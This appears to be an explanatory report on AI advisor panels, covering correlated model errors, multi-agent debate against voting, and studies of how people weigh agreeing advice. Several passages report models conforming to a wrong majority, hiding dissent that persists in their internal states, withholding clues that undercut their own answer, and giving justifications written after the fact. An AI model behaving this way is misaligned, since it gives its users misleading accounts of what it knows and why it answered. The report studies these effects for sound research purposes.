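**Different instructions** to the same model do even less to make its mistakes differ, and personas had similarly little effect in the Delphi panels. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to win a mathematics competition by assigning different solution strategies, such as working backwards, to repeated runs of one model, but this did not produce the expected gain. In Kohli's tests, rewording the instructions left the effective number of advisors unchanged, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it slightly.

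**Combining models of different ability** looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent advisors from 1.9 to 3.8 on the 400 comparisons. But the formula doesn't account for accuracy, and an advisor can be independent simply by making many mistakes the others don't make. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of those comparisons, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On the 300 harder comparisons, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

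*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains why neither result is surprising. The most accurate models form the best panel when errors are independent, but when errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can be worth including. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best panel of five included a very small model and scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model. However, the researchers picked that panel after seeing the answers, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. To choose a panel this way, the official would need past reports with known outcomes.

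Differences in how models write may indicate whether they make the same mistakes when there are no known outcomes to check. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They compressed pairs of answers together, as one would compress a computer file. If two texts share patterns, the compressed pair is not much larger than one text compressed alone. They then removed the part of the result due only to how often each character appeared.

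Models whose texts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Shared failure was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar. The rank correlation between difference in text patterns and shared mistakes was negative on all ten benchmarks but weak, averaging −0.22. Difference in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel of models chosen for their different text patterns gives better answers.

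People may add more variety than another model would. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models are equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours the humans because the annotators' majority answer was treated as correct, even when it was a mistake.

**Different data and tools** have the strongest supporting argument but the least evidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that models trained on separate data, or able to look things up and run checks, could avoid making the same errors, but they did not test this. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no internet access or tools. Two of their ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and at most one of the 15 models answered each correctly. Adding another model that worked from memory would have helped little, but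 giving the models the resolution might have let them answer both.

The official can arrange this kind of variety without finding unusual models, for instance by giving one advisor the crane's delivery records and another the certificate issuer's register. But if all three advisors use the same faulty database, it becomes a new source of shared mistakes.

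## What happens to AI answers when models read each other

AI advisors that already share many mistakes can pick up more mistakes by reading each other's answers. Most tests of this use multi-agent debate, in which models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Unlike in the adversarial debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, nobody assigns the models opposite answers and no judge picks a winner.

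For the official's three advisors, a multi-agent debate would go like this:

1. Each advisor reads the safety report and answers separately.
2. Each advisor receives the report again, together with its own answer and the other advisors' answers and reasons.
3. Each advisor gives a new answer.
4. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, the majority of the latest answers becomes the panel's verdict.

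### Two controls

A debating panel can beat a single model even if the exchange is useless, because the panel has several answers to vote on and each model gets to think again. A fair test therefore compares debate with a vote over the first answers, which the debate produces anyway. It also compares debate with reflection, in which each model gets the same number of extra turns but doesn't see the others' answers.

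Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made both comparisons with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. A vote over the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after debate, in which the copies read each other's answers and reasons on the questions where they had disagreed, and to the same 77.35% after reflection. Compared with reflection, debate corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

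Reflection alone changed 37% of the answers on the disputed questions, so an official who sees advisors change their answers during a debate can't assume that the other advisors caused the changes. Individual copies were right on these questions 42.2% of the time after reflection and 45.9% after debate, but the majority's verdict was no more accurate after debate than after reflection.

Debate is also expensive, and the money could buy more separate answers instead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many. Let K be the number of advisors, T the number of rounds including the first, and r the fraction of a separate answer's total tokens that the model writes rather than reads:

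separate answers for the same tokens = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With three advisors, three rounds and r = 0.5, one debate costs as much as 15 separate answers.

*PACE* also re-examines nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a vote or another way of combining separate answers. On average, the systems scored 4.2 percentage points below these combined answers or baselines with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average is weak evidence of how often exchange fails in general.

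### Debate against a simple vote

The best-known comparison comes from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense, and picking the better of two chatbot replies. These are the average scores when every copy could read every other copy:

| Model | One copy | Vote over first answers | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
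|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the arithmetic benchmark accounts for the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate. Voting got 99% of the arithmetic right and debate got 76%, but on the other benchmarks voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led without arithmetic, by 69.7% to 67.2%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate adds little to voting than that debate does worse than voting.

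A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave a similar result. On school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3% and the best form of debate 94.0%. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports that on medicine the vote scored 91.2%, and debates in which all copies read each other scored between 90.8% and 91.5%. Choi and colleagues saw a gain on medical questions when they gave copies of the small Qwen model different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, with debate scoring 84.2% against 82.4% for the vote. On school mathematics with personas, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

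### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

Suppose each of the official's three advisors has an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one. To answer, it draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each:

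| Right answers among the three | How often | Balls for the right answer | Chance of being right next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8 of 13 | 61.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, is exactly 70%. The advisor is sometimes better off and sometimes worse off, but the average stays the same in this round and every later one.

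The majority vote gets slightly worse because all three advisors have read the same answers, which makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. After one round, the majority is right 78.0% of the time, down from 78.4%. If each answer they read counts for ten balls instead of one, the majority is right only 74.5% of the time, although each advisor on its own is still right 70% of the time.

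The theorem holds only if an advisor's chance of being right equals the average chance of the advisors it reads (itself included). Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition, but advisors of different ability don't, because a weak advisor can become more accurate by reading a strong one, and the strong one can become less accurate. The model also assumes that advisors count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. If pointing out a forged date on page 14 persuades the others more easily than a false reassurance does, the right answer has an advantage and average accuracy can rise.

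*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues. In their model, agents use each other's answers to infer an underlying concept, and under certain conditions the answer after debate is more likely to be right than the first vote. The two theorems make different assumptions about what an advisor learns from another's answer, so only a test can show which one fits a given panel.

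Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple rule for such a test. If g is the chance that a wrong advisor becomes right in a round, h is the chance that a right one becomes wrong, and both stay constant, average accuracy moves towards g / (g + h). With g = 30% and h = 10%, that is 75%. Advisors who start at 70% improve to 72% after one round. Those who start at 90% fall to 84% because they have more right answers to lose, even though a wrong advisor is three times as likely to change as a right one.

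### Right answers that disappear

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often made a panel's majority answer less accurate. They formed ten different panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and had each debate for two rounds. The majority's accuracy fell in all ten panels on common-sense questions, in seven on exam questions from many subjects, and in four on school mathematics.

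Many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the largest was not. A panel of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on the exam questions. A panel of GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions, but GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on its own, so using it alone would have been better than consulting all three.

Overall, models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with them. Hao and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how many of a GPT-4o copy's four peers were right. The copies ended up right 5.6% of the time with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three.

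Right peers were still somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. After adjusting for how many peers supported the copy's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that copies with a wrong answer and at least one right peer switched to the right answer 40.4% of the time. Copies with a right answer switched to a wrong one 32.1% of the time, which makes the ratio 1.26. In the earlier calculation with three advisors who are each right 70% of the time, an exchange beat the vote only if a lone right advisor was more than 2.33 times as persuasive as a lone wrong one. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them helps explain why the vote gained nothing over reflection.

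### Three copies that debate or reflect

The official needs more than accuracy from a panel, because disagreement is also a warning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how debate affects that warning. They wrote and collected 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and the refusal of unsafe requests. Three copies of a model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In the control condition, the copies reflected for three rounds instead.

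| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, debate compared with first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Panels that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity and kept the first majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The first two rows cover questions that have a known, non-numerical answer and to which every copy gave a readable reply. Debate led to higher accuracy than reflection only for Llama, mainly because reflection lowered Llama's accuracy.

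Batra and colleagues then extended the debate to twelve rounds on 600 questions. Where the copies had disagreed at first, between 94% and 99% of the debating panels were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the reflecting panels. By the effective-number formula, three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters (error correlations of 0.90 to 0.97), and three reflecting copies to 1.70 to 2.10 (correlations of 0.21 to 0.38). These figures exclude questions on which the copies agreed from the start. Including them would probably make the reflecting copies look less independent too.

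This is a poor trade for an official who sends an inspector whenever the advisors disagree, because the official would gain about one point of accuracy but lose almost every warning on the reports that had divided the panel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, which gave difficult exam questions to five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, had a similar result. After debate, the copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

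Batra and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and every panel consisted of copies of one model. They don't claim that the effects would be the same size in other panels.

### What makes a model change its answer

One advantage of open models of this size is that researchers can stop them partway and look inside. Batra and colleagues took cases in which a copy changed its answer after reading the others' messages, and forced it to answer just after it had read them, before it had written any reasoning. In Qwen, 65% of these forced answers already matched the copy's eventual new answer, compared with 22% when copies changed their answers during reflection. The corresponding figures were 52% and 35% in Llama, and 49% and 13% in Gemma.

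Adding meaningless filler before the forced answer barely changed Qwen's result, but inserting reasoning about a different question nearly removed the gap. So in many cases the model seems to settle on the new answer while reading and write the justification afterwards. The official should be careful with an advisor's explanation of why it adopted the others' view.

When a copy of Qwen saw only the other copy's answer, its odds of preferring that answer to its own earlier one rose by a factor of 1.8. When it saw the other copy's reasons without the stated answer, the odds rose by a factor of 3.7. Reasons therefore had more influence than bare answers, and this included reasons for wrong answers.

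They also varied how the prompt described the source:

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of poor track record | odds × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| Professor instead of ordinary member of the public | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| Same text, labelled as the copy's own earlier answer | × 2.1 | × 3.0 | × 3.7 |

A source described as a professor with a poor track record had less influence than a source with no description. Moving a message to a different place in the prompt barely changed its influence. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers blocked attention to the other copies' messages, the influence of those messages disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell by 80% in Qwen, which has a second way to carry information from earlier text.

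If the official has a reliable record of each advisor's past accuracy, sharing it with the panel could be useful, because the better advisors should then have more influence. But an invented or outdated record would influence the panel just as much as a reliable one.

### Public agreement and private answers

A model that adopts the majority's answer in a debate may still give its original answer when asked separately. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that in four models, agents that gave up a correct answer to join a majority still represented the premise behind that answer in their internal activations, which cannot be detected by counting matching statements.

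Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use private questioning to work out when a discussion can rescue a panel from a wrong majority. After each round, they ask every agent for its answer again and tell it that nobody else will see the reply. Their model has three quantities:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
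- a is how often such an agent also gives the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how much more often visible dissent leads agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A small right minority grows if voiced dissent corrects more agents than silence converts, which means (1 − c)γ > ca. The critical rate of withholding is therefore:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.55, so a small minority with the right answer dies out if agents hide their disagreement more than 55% of the time. The threshold applies only when each agent reads at least three others, so it fits a panel of four or more better than the official's panel of three.

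In tests with nine models on hidden-profile tasks, discussion helped less the further a panel was above its critical rate. Telling the agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased the gain. Reasoning models were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well, and they tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest.

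There is less evidence on recent large models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels of GPT-5.6 models and mixed panels of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. The members ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons, far more often than the small models in the other experiments. But opinion questions have no right answer to converge on, so it isn't clear whether these models would also keep their initial answers about a safety report, or whether they should.

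Qian also told members to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones, while their answers hardly changed. An official who reads a cordial exchange between advisors may therefore learn mostly how they were instructed to behave.

### Where exchange could still help

*PACE* lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the advisors have different facts, something outside the panel checks changes to their answers, or their errors differ.

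Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a hidden-profile test in which five copies of Llama-3.1-8B received partly different facts. Debate found the right option 18.2% of the time, and a vote over separate answers using about as many tokens found it 1.0% of the time. Both did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Copies that received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%. One copy with all the facts scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Some facts went to all five copies, and in 94% of cases at least one copy failed to mention some of the other facts it had received. These results are another reason to give each advisor the whole file where possible.

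An outside check looks more promising in theory. Take the advisors whose accuracy falls from 90% to 84% after a round of debate. Suppose an advisor may change its answer only if the change passes a check, such as a comparison with the delivery records, and that the check passes 90% of changes from wrong to right. Debate then improves accuracy as long as the check passes fewer than 30% of changes from right to wrong. That standard is fairly easy to meet for a question about dates, but it may be hard to meet for one about a contractor's honesty.

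Mixing different models in a panel helps less than one might hope. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed panels of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not substantially outperform the best panel of identical models. In *PACE*, combining Llama with Qwen made their errors less correlated but did not noticeably improve the vote.

### Changing the exchange

The simplest remedy is fewer exchanges. In *ARMOR-MAD* (2026), different models answer separately and debate only if their first answers disagree enough. If the official's three advisors split on 25% of reports and then debate for two rounds, they make an average of 4.5 model calls per report, compared with nine if they always debate. Unanimous first answers also keep their value as separate evidence because the models haven't read each other's answers.

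**Anonymous messages** reduce deference. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that told a model which answer was its own and which came from a peer. With labels, copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that disagreed with a peer on medical questions switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. Without labels, they switched 51% of the time and kept their own answer 49% of the time. Changes from right to wrong fell by 64%, while changes from wrong to right fell by only 15%. These changes in individual answers may not improve the final vote.

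Hiding a model's own answer from it can also backfire. In *Silent Dissent*, doing so raised the rate at which the small Qwen3.5-4B model adopted the majority's answer from 8% to 89%. The evidence on labels conflicts even for a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the anonymity experiment, labels shifted the model towards its peer's answer, but Batra and colleagues found that it gave text more weight when the text carried its own label. Hiding which company built each advisor carries little risk, but the official should test the panel before hiding an advisor's first answer from it.

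Hiding vote counts from the advisors is an obvious remedy to try, since Hashemi and colleagues showed that counts alone can shift models' choices, but none of these experiments tests it by itself. Batra and colleagues' results suggest that it would leave most of the influence in place, because reasons without a stated answer had more effect than an answer without reasons. The advisors would at least be responding to reasons, which they can check.

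Instructing models has had mixed results. Asking them to be honest helped in Mansuri and colleagues' tests, but Wynn and colleagues told models to maximise a payoff for correct answers and found no significant drop in how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones.

**Protecting right answers** would help a great deal, but it requires knowing which answers are right. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze each right answer as soon as a copy gave it, the average score after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Without the key, they used the majority as a guide, for example by having copies that agreed with it keep their answers. This raised the score for two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% from counting the first answers as votes.

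Training can more directly protect correct answers held by a minority of models. DEAR, a method in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), trains a model to choose which peers to consult and how to revise its answer. On a test of common misconceptions, models in a correct minority switched to the wrong majority answer 18% of the time, down from 42% in ordinary debate, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 80.8%. On school mathematics, such switches also became much less common, but accuracy rose by only half a point. Both comparisons are with ordinary debate, so they don't show how much DEAR would improve on a vote over the models' first answers.

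**Overturning the majority** after the debate is another option. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 39% of them, and the outvoted model was right in about a quarter of those splits. Always siding with the minority would reduce accuracy, so the researchers trained a small statistical classifier to identify the splits where the minority was right. It used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority held its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments.

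When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81% of the time. A language model that judged the same debates did more harm than good. He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions, using the known answers, so it would probably do worse on new questions. They also had 686 disagreements with known answers to learn from. Few officials will have that many past safety reports on which the advisors disagreed and an inspector later established the truth.

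## How people weigh advisors who agree or disagree

However the advisors reach their answers, the official must decide how far to follow them. Even the best panel can't help an official who ignores it, and misleading advice does the most harm when the official trusts it too readily.

### How far advice moves people

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, so an official who first estimated 100 hours of repair work and then read an advisor's estimate of 200 would typically settle on 139.

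The advisor's description made the clearest difference. People gave advisors a weight of 0.32 when the description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. In the example, changing the description alone could shift the person's answer by up to 16 hours. People also gave neutrally described advisors more weight on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts of share prices (0.55), than on questions with one correct answer (0.35). Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39.

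An average of 0.39 is below the 0.5 of equal weighting. That looks like stubbornness, but it costs surprisingly little. Set the variance of the official's own error to 1, let v be the variance of the error in the advice, and assume that the two errors are independent. If the official gives the advice a weight of w, then:

error variance of the final estimate = (1 − w)² + w² × v

With one equally good advisor (v = 1), a weight of 0.5 cuts the error variance to 0.50 and a weight of 0.39 cuts it to 0.52. With a panel of three, the cost depends on how alike the advisors' errors are. The table gives the error variance as a percentage of what the official would have without advice, assuming that each advisor is as accurate as the official:

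| Panel of three | Best weight on the panel's average | Error at the best weight | Error at 0.39 | Error at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 25% | 42% | 25% |
| Error correlation of 0.6 | 0.58 | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Two copied the third | 0.50 | 50% | 52% | 63% |

An official who gives three independent advisors a combined weight of only 0.39 wastes much of what they know. If two of the advisors copied the third, that weight is nearly ideal, and counting all four opinions equally, including the official's own, does worse. When the correlation between advisors is 0.6, roughly that between leading AI models, the two approaches perform about equally well. Telling someone with an AI panel to listen to advice more is therefore poor guidance unless the panel's independence is known.

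It is less certain that people give a panel's advice a weight of 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found no difference in weight between one piece of advice and several, but fewer than 6% of the studies they analyzed involved several.

An average weight can also hide what individuals do. If 39% of people adopted the advice completely and 61% ignored it, the average weight would still be 0.39, but nobody would have combined the advice with their own opinion. If each person had one advisor who was as accurate as they were, their errors would be as large as if they had never asked. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromising was the most common response, and people seldom adopted advice outright. But the studies varied a lot, and in some of them people rejected the advice more often than they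 compromised.

People may also choose which advisors to listen to. Earlier research suggested that they give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close or very distant than to advice in between. Discounting distant advice can make the final estimate less accurate. Suppose the site needs 150 hours, the official's first estimate is 100, and three separate advisors answer 110, 150 and 190. Averaging all four numbers gives 137.5, but if the official drops 190 as absurd, the average is 120.

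Taking the median would guard against a wild guess. Dropping whatever is furthest from one's own opinion mostly protects the opinion.

### Agreement that comes from one source

A spurious consensus is agreement that arises because the sources depend on one another, as when three advisors give the same answer after copying each other. It would do little harm if people recognized it.

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The researchers sampled those other estimates either independently or in a way that made them depend on one another. Participants were more accurate after seeing independent opinions, but more confident after seeing dependent ones. An earlier summary of the experiments by Yaniv and colleagues reports that participants knew how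 the opinions had been sampled on each trial, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. The proposed explanation is that people attend to whether opinions agree and neglect why they agree. Independent opinions often conflict, which makes them look less informative than they are.

This experiment was flawed, however, because the dependent opinions not only agreed with each other more but were also closer to the participant's own first estimate. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, therefore added a condition in which dependent advisors agreed with each other but were far from the participant's estimate. Independent advice still improved judgements more, but the result for confidence mostly did not hold up. People were confident when the advice was near their own estimate, rather than when the advisors agreed.

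Advisors who copied one another and all answer 200 may not reassure an official whose own estimate is 100, but answers of 98, 100 and 103 will. The official could easily cause that agreement by mentioning the estimate before asking the advisors. *A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) proposes that people weigh both how close the advice is to their own estimate and how much the advisors agree, because each makes the information overall look more consistent. Either way, it seems wise for officials not to tell the advisors their own estimate.

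### Measuring how much people double-count

The calorie experiments show that dependent opinions can mislead people, but not how much of the dependence people overlook. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Correlation neglect means treating dependent sources as if each were new evidence.

In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, first described in 2013, participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

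- In the uncorrelated condition, participants received the four numbers as they were. The best estimate is their average, 7.75.
- In the correlated condition, participants saw the first computer's 12 and three reports from intermediaries. Each intermediary had averaged the 12 with one of the other numbers, so the reports were 10.5, 11 and 6.

Participants in the correlated condition knew this rule and could undo it. The report of 6, for example, must come from 2 × 6 − 12 = 0. Someone who undid all three would again arrive at 7.75. Someone who took the reports at face value would average 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 and arrive at about 9.88, having counted the first computer's number several times. The measure of neglect places each answer between these two:

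neglect = (stated estimate − correct average) / (face-value average − correct average)

A value of 0 means the person fully corrected for the shared source, and 1 means they did not correct for it at all. An answer of 9.2 in this round scores 0.68.

That was also the median across the 47 participants in the correlated condition, according to the figures in Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. In the uncorrelated condition the median was 0.05. Tripling the stakes hardly helped, with a median of 0.65, and participants did not improve over the ten rounds. Neglect makes people swing too far towards whatever the shared source reported, and it lowered their earnings, which averaged €10.25 in the correlated condition and €12.92 in the uncorrelated condition. It does not make every answer worse. The container in the example held 10 items, so the person who answered 9.2 was closer than the person who answered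 7.75.

The median also doesn't show how much participants differed. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% made almost the full correction and the other 83% made very little (a neglect of 0.79).

In a simpler version of the task, median neglect fell to 0.00, though individual answers still varied widely and some participants remained far off. Most people evidently can do the arithmetic but don't think of it when the situation is moderately complicated. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that drawing people's attention to the correlation and to the separate signals behind it had large effects.

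An official with a conferring panel has a harder problem than these participants did. Suppose the first advisor estimates 160 hours. The other two would each have said 100 on their own, but after reading the first answer they move halfway towards it and say 130. The official sees 160, 130 and 130, which average 140, while the advisors' independent estimates average 120. With a neglect of 0.68, the official would settle on about 134. This assumes the official knows the advisors moved exactly halfway. Nobody will know that about three language models, so even the careful 17% could not calculate the right correction.

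If the panel kept its private first answers, the official can read 160, 100 and 100. This is the uncorrelated condition, in which people made almost no error of this kind.

### When people notice a shared source

Advisors usually give words as well as numbers. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Each group had 80 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

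Compared with the group that read one article on each side, citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were good at recalling which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

They may have been right, since an expert chosen by four different journalists may be especially good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, because students aren't qualified to vet an economist. The gap between true and false consensus was 1 point. In another experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving a rating, and the gap was 3 points.

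When asked directly which they would find more believable, half of the participants chose articles that cite different sources, 16% chose articles that cite the same source, and a third saw no difference. Even those who chose different sources did not reliably discount the repeated expert. I would put less weight on this result, because it rests on about 40 people per group, and the gap among them was 6 points, larger than in the other experiments.

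In the final experiment, the articles were about whether a bear had been seen at a school, and people correctly discounted repetition. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while one witness quoted four times raised it by only 4. So people do not just count articles. They seem to understand that quoting a witness again adds no new sighting, but they do not apply the same reasoning to an expert's opinion about an economy.

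The official asks about both matters of fact and matters of judgment. If three advisors say that the crane was on site in March, and two of them cite the first, the official will probably notice that only one has looked at the delivery record. But when all three say that the contractor seems competent, the official may well count three separate opinions, even if two of the advisors relied on the first. Unfortunately, nobody can check an answer of this kind against a document.

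### Three AI advisors, or five

None of these experiments used AI advisors, but Tsuchiya and Baba did in the experiment where people predicted incomes, reoffending and second dates with help from one, three or five of them.

Three advisors were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 68%. On reoffending, panel size made no reliable difference. Five advisors were not reliably better than one on any task.

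These gains are modest. On the dating task, every advisor was right on exactly 70% of the cases, so the typical participant would have scored higher by always copying any one of them.

More interesting is what happened when participants disagreed with the majority of a panel of three. The table shows how often they switched to the majority when it was right, and how often they kept their own answer when the majority was wrong:

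| Task | Switched to a right majority: split panel | Unanimous panel | Resisted a wrong majority: split panel | Unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 65% | 32% |

Unanimity made people much more likely to accept both good and bad advice, but did not help them tell the two apart. Their judgement can be measured by adding the rate at which they accepted good advice to the rate at which they resisted bad advice, for the same kind of panel. A person who switched equally often whether the majority was right or wrong would score 100%, and a person with perfect judgement would score 200%. On incomes, the total was 106% for split panels and 111% for unanimous ones. For unanimous panels, it was 96% on reoffending and 91% on dating. These totals are rough because each participant saw only a few cases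 of each kind, but they are all close to 100%. When participants disagreed with the panel, they responded to how strong the majority was and had little sense of whether it was right.

These advisors never saw each other's answers, so the experiment cannot show how people treat advisors who agree because they have conferred. People are bad at discounting agreement that comes from shared sources, so there is little reason to expect them to be much more careful with such advisors.

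A single dissenting advisor clearly reduces deference to the majority. With five advisors on the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when all five opposed them and 38% when one took their side. On the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. On the income task, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants' confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a two-to-one split. If an exchange between advisors persuades the last dissenter to give way, the official loses what seems to be the most effective check on deference.

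More disagreement is not always better, though. When five advisors split four to one, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. When they split three to two, accuracy did not reliably improve, and some participants found disagreement confusing. This may be why five advisors did no better than three, or the extra advisors may have had little to add.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 new participants three advisors with faces, names and a conversational tone. These features changed neither accuracy nor how much people relied on the panel, so the official need not worry much about them.

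### An earlier test of second opinions

An older experiment looked less promising for panels. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's predictions, 15 of which were correct. Some also saw a second opinion from another person.

The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI. In a second experiment with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the same human opinions came from another AI model. The label made no detectable difference. In two of the four groups, accuracy was significantly lower than without a second opinion.

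This is weaker evidence against second opinions than it appears, because Lu and colleagues deliberately included some bad advisors, who agreed with the AI on only about 30% of the reviews. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so an advisor who agreed with it that rarely could be right on 11 at most. Advice that close to guessing should not improve anyone's accuracy. The useful finding is that people generally trusted the AI less when the second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right, which is much the same failure of discernment as in the Japanese experiment.

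In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed the AI less when it was wrong, without rejecting it more when it was right. This happened only if the second advisor usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't, so the result is worth testing on AI panels but doesn't yet justify showing second opinions only on request.

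### Should the official decide before seeing the advice?

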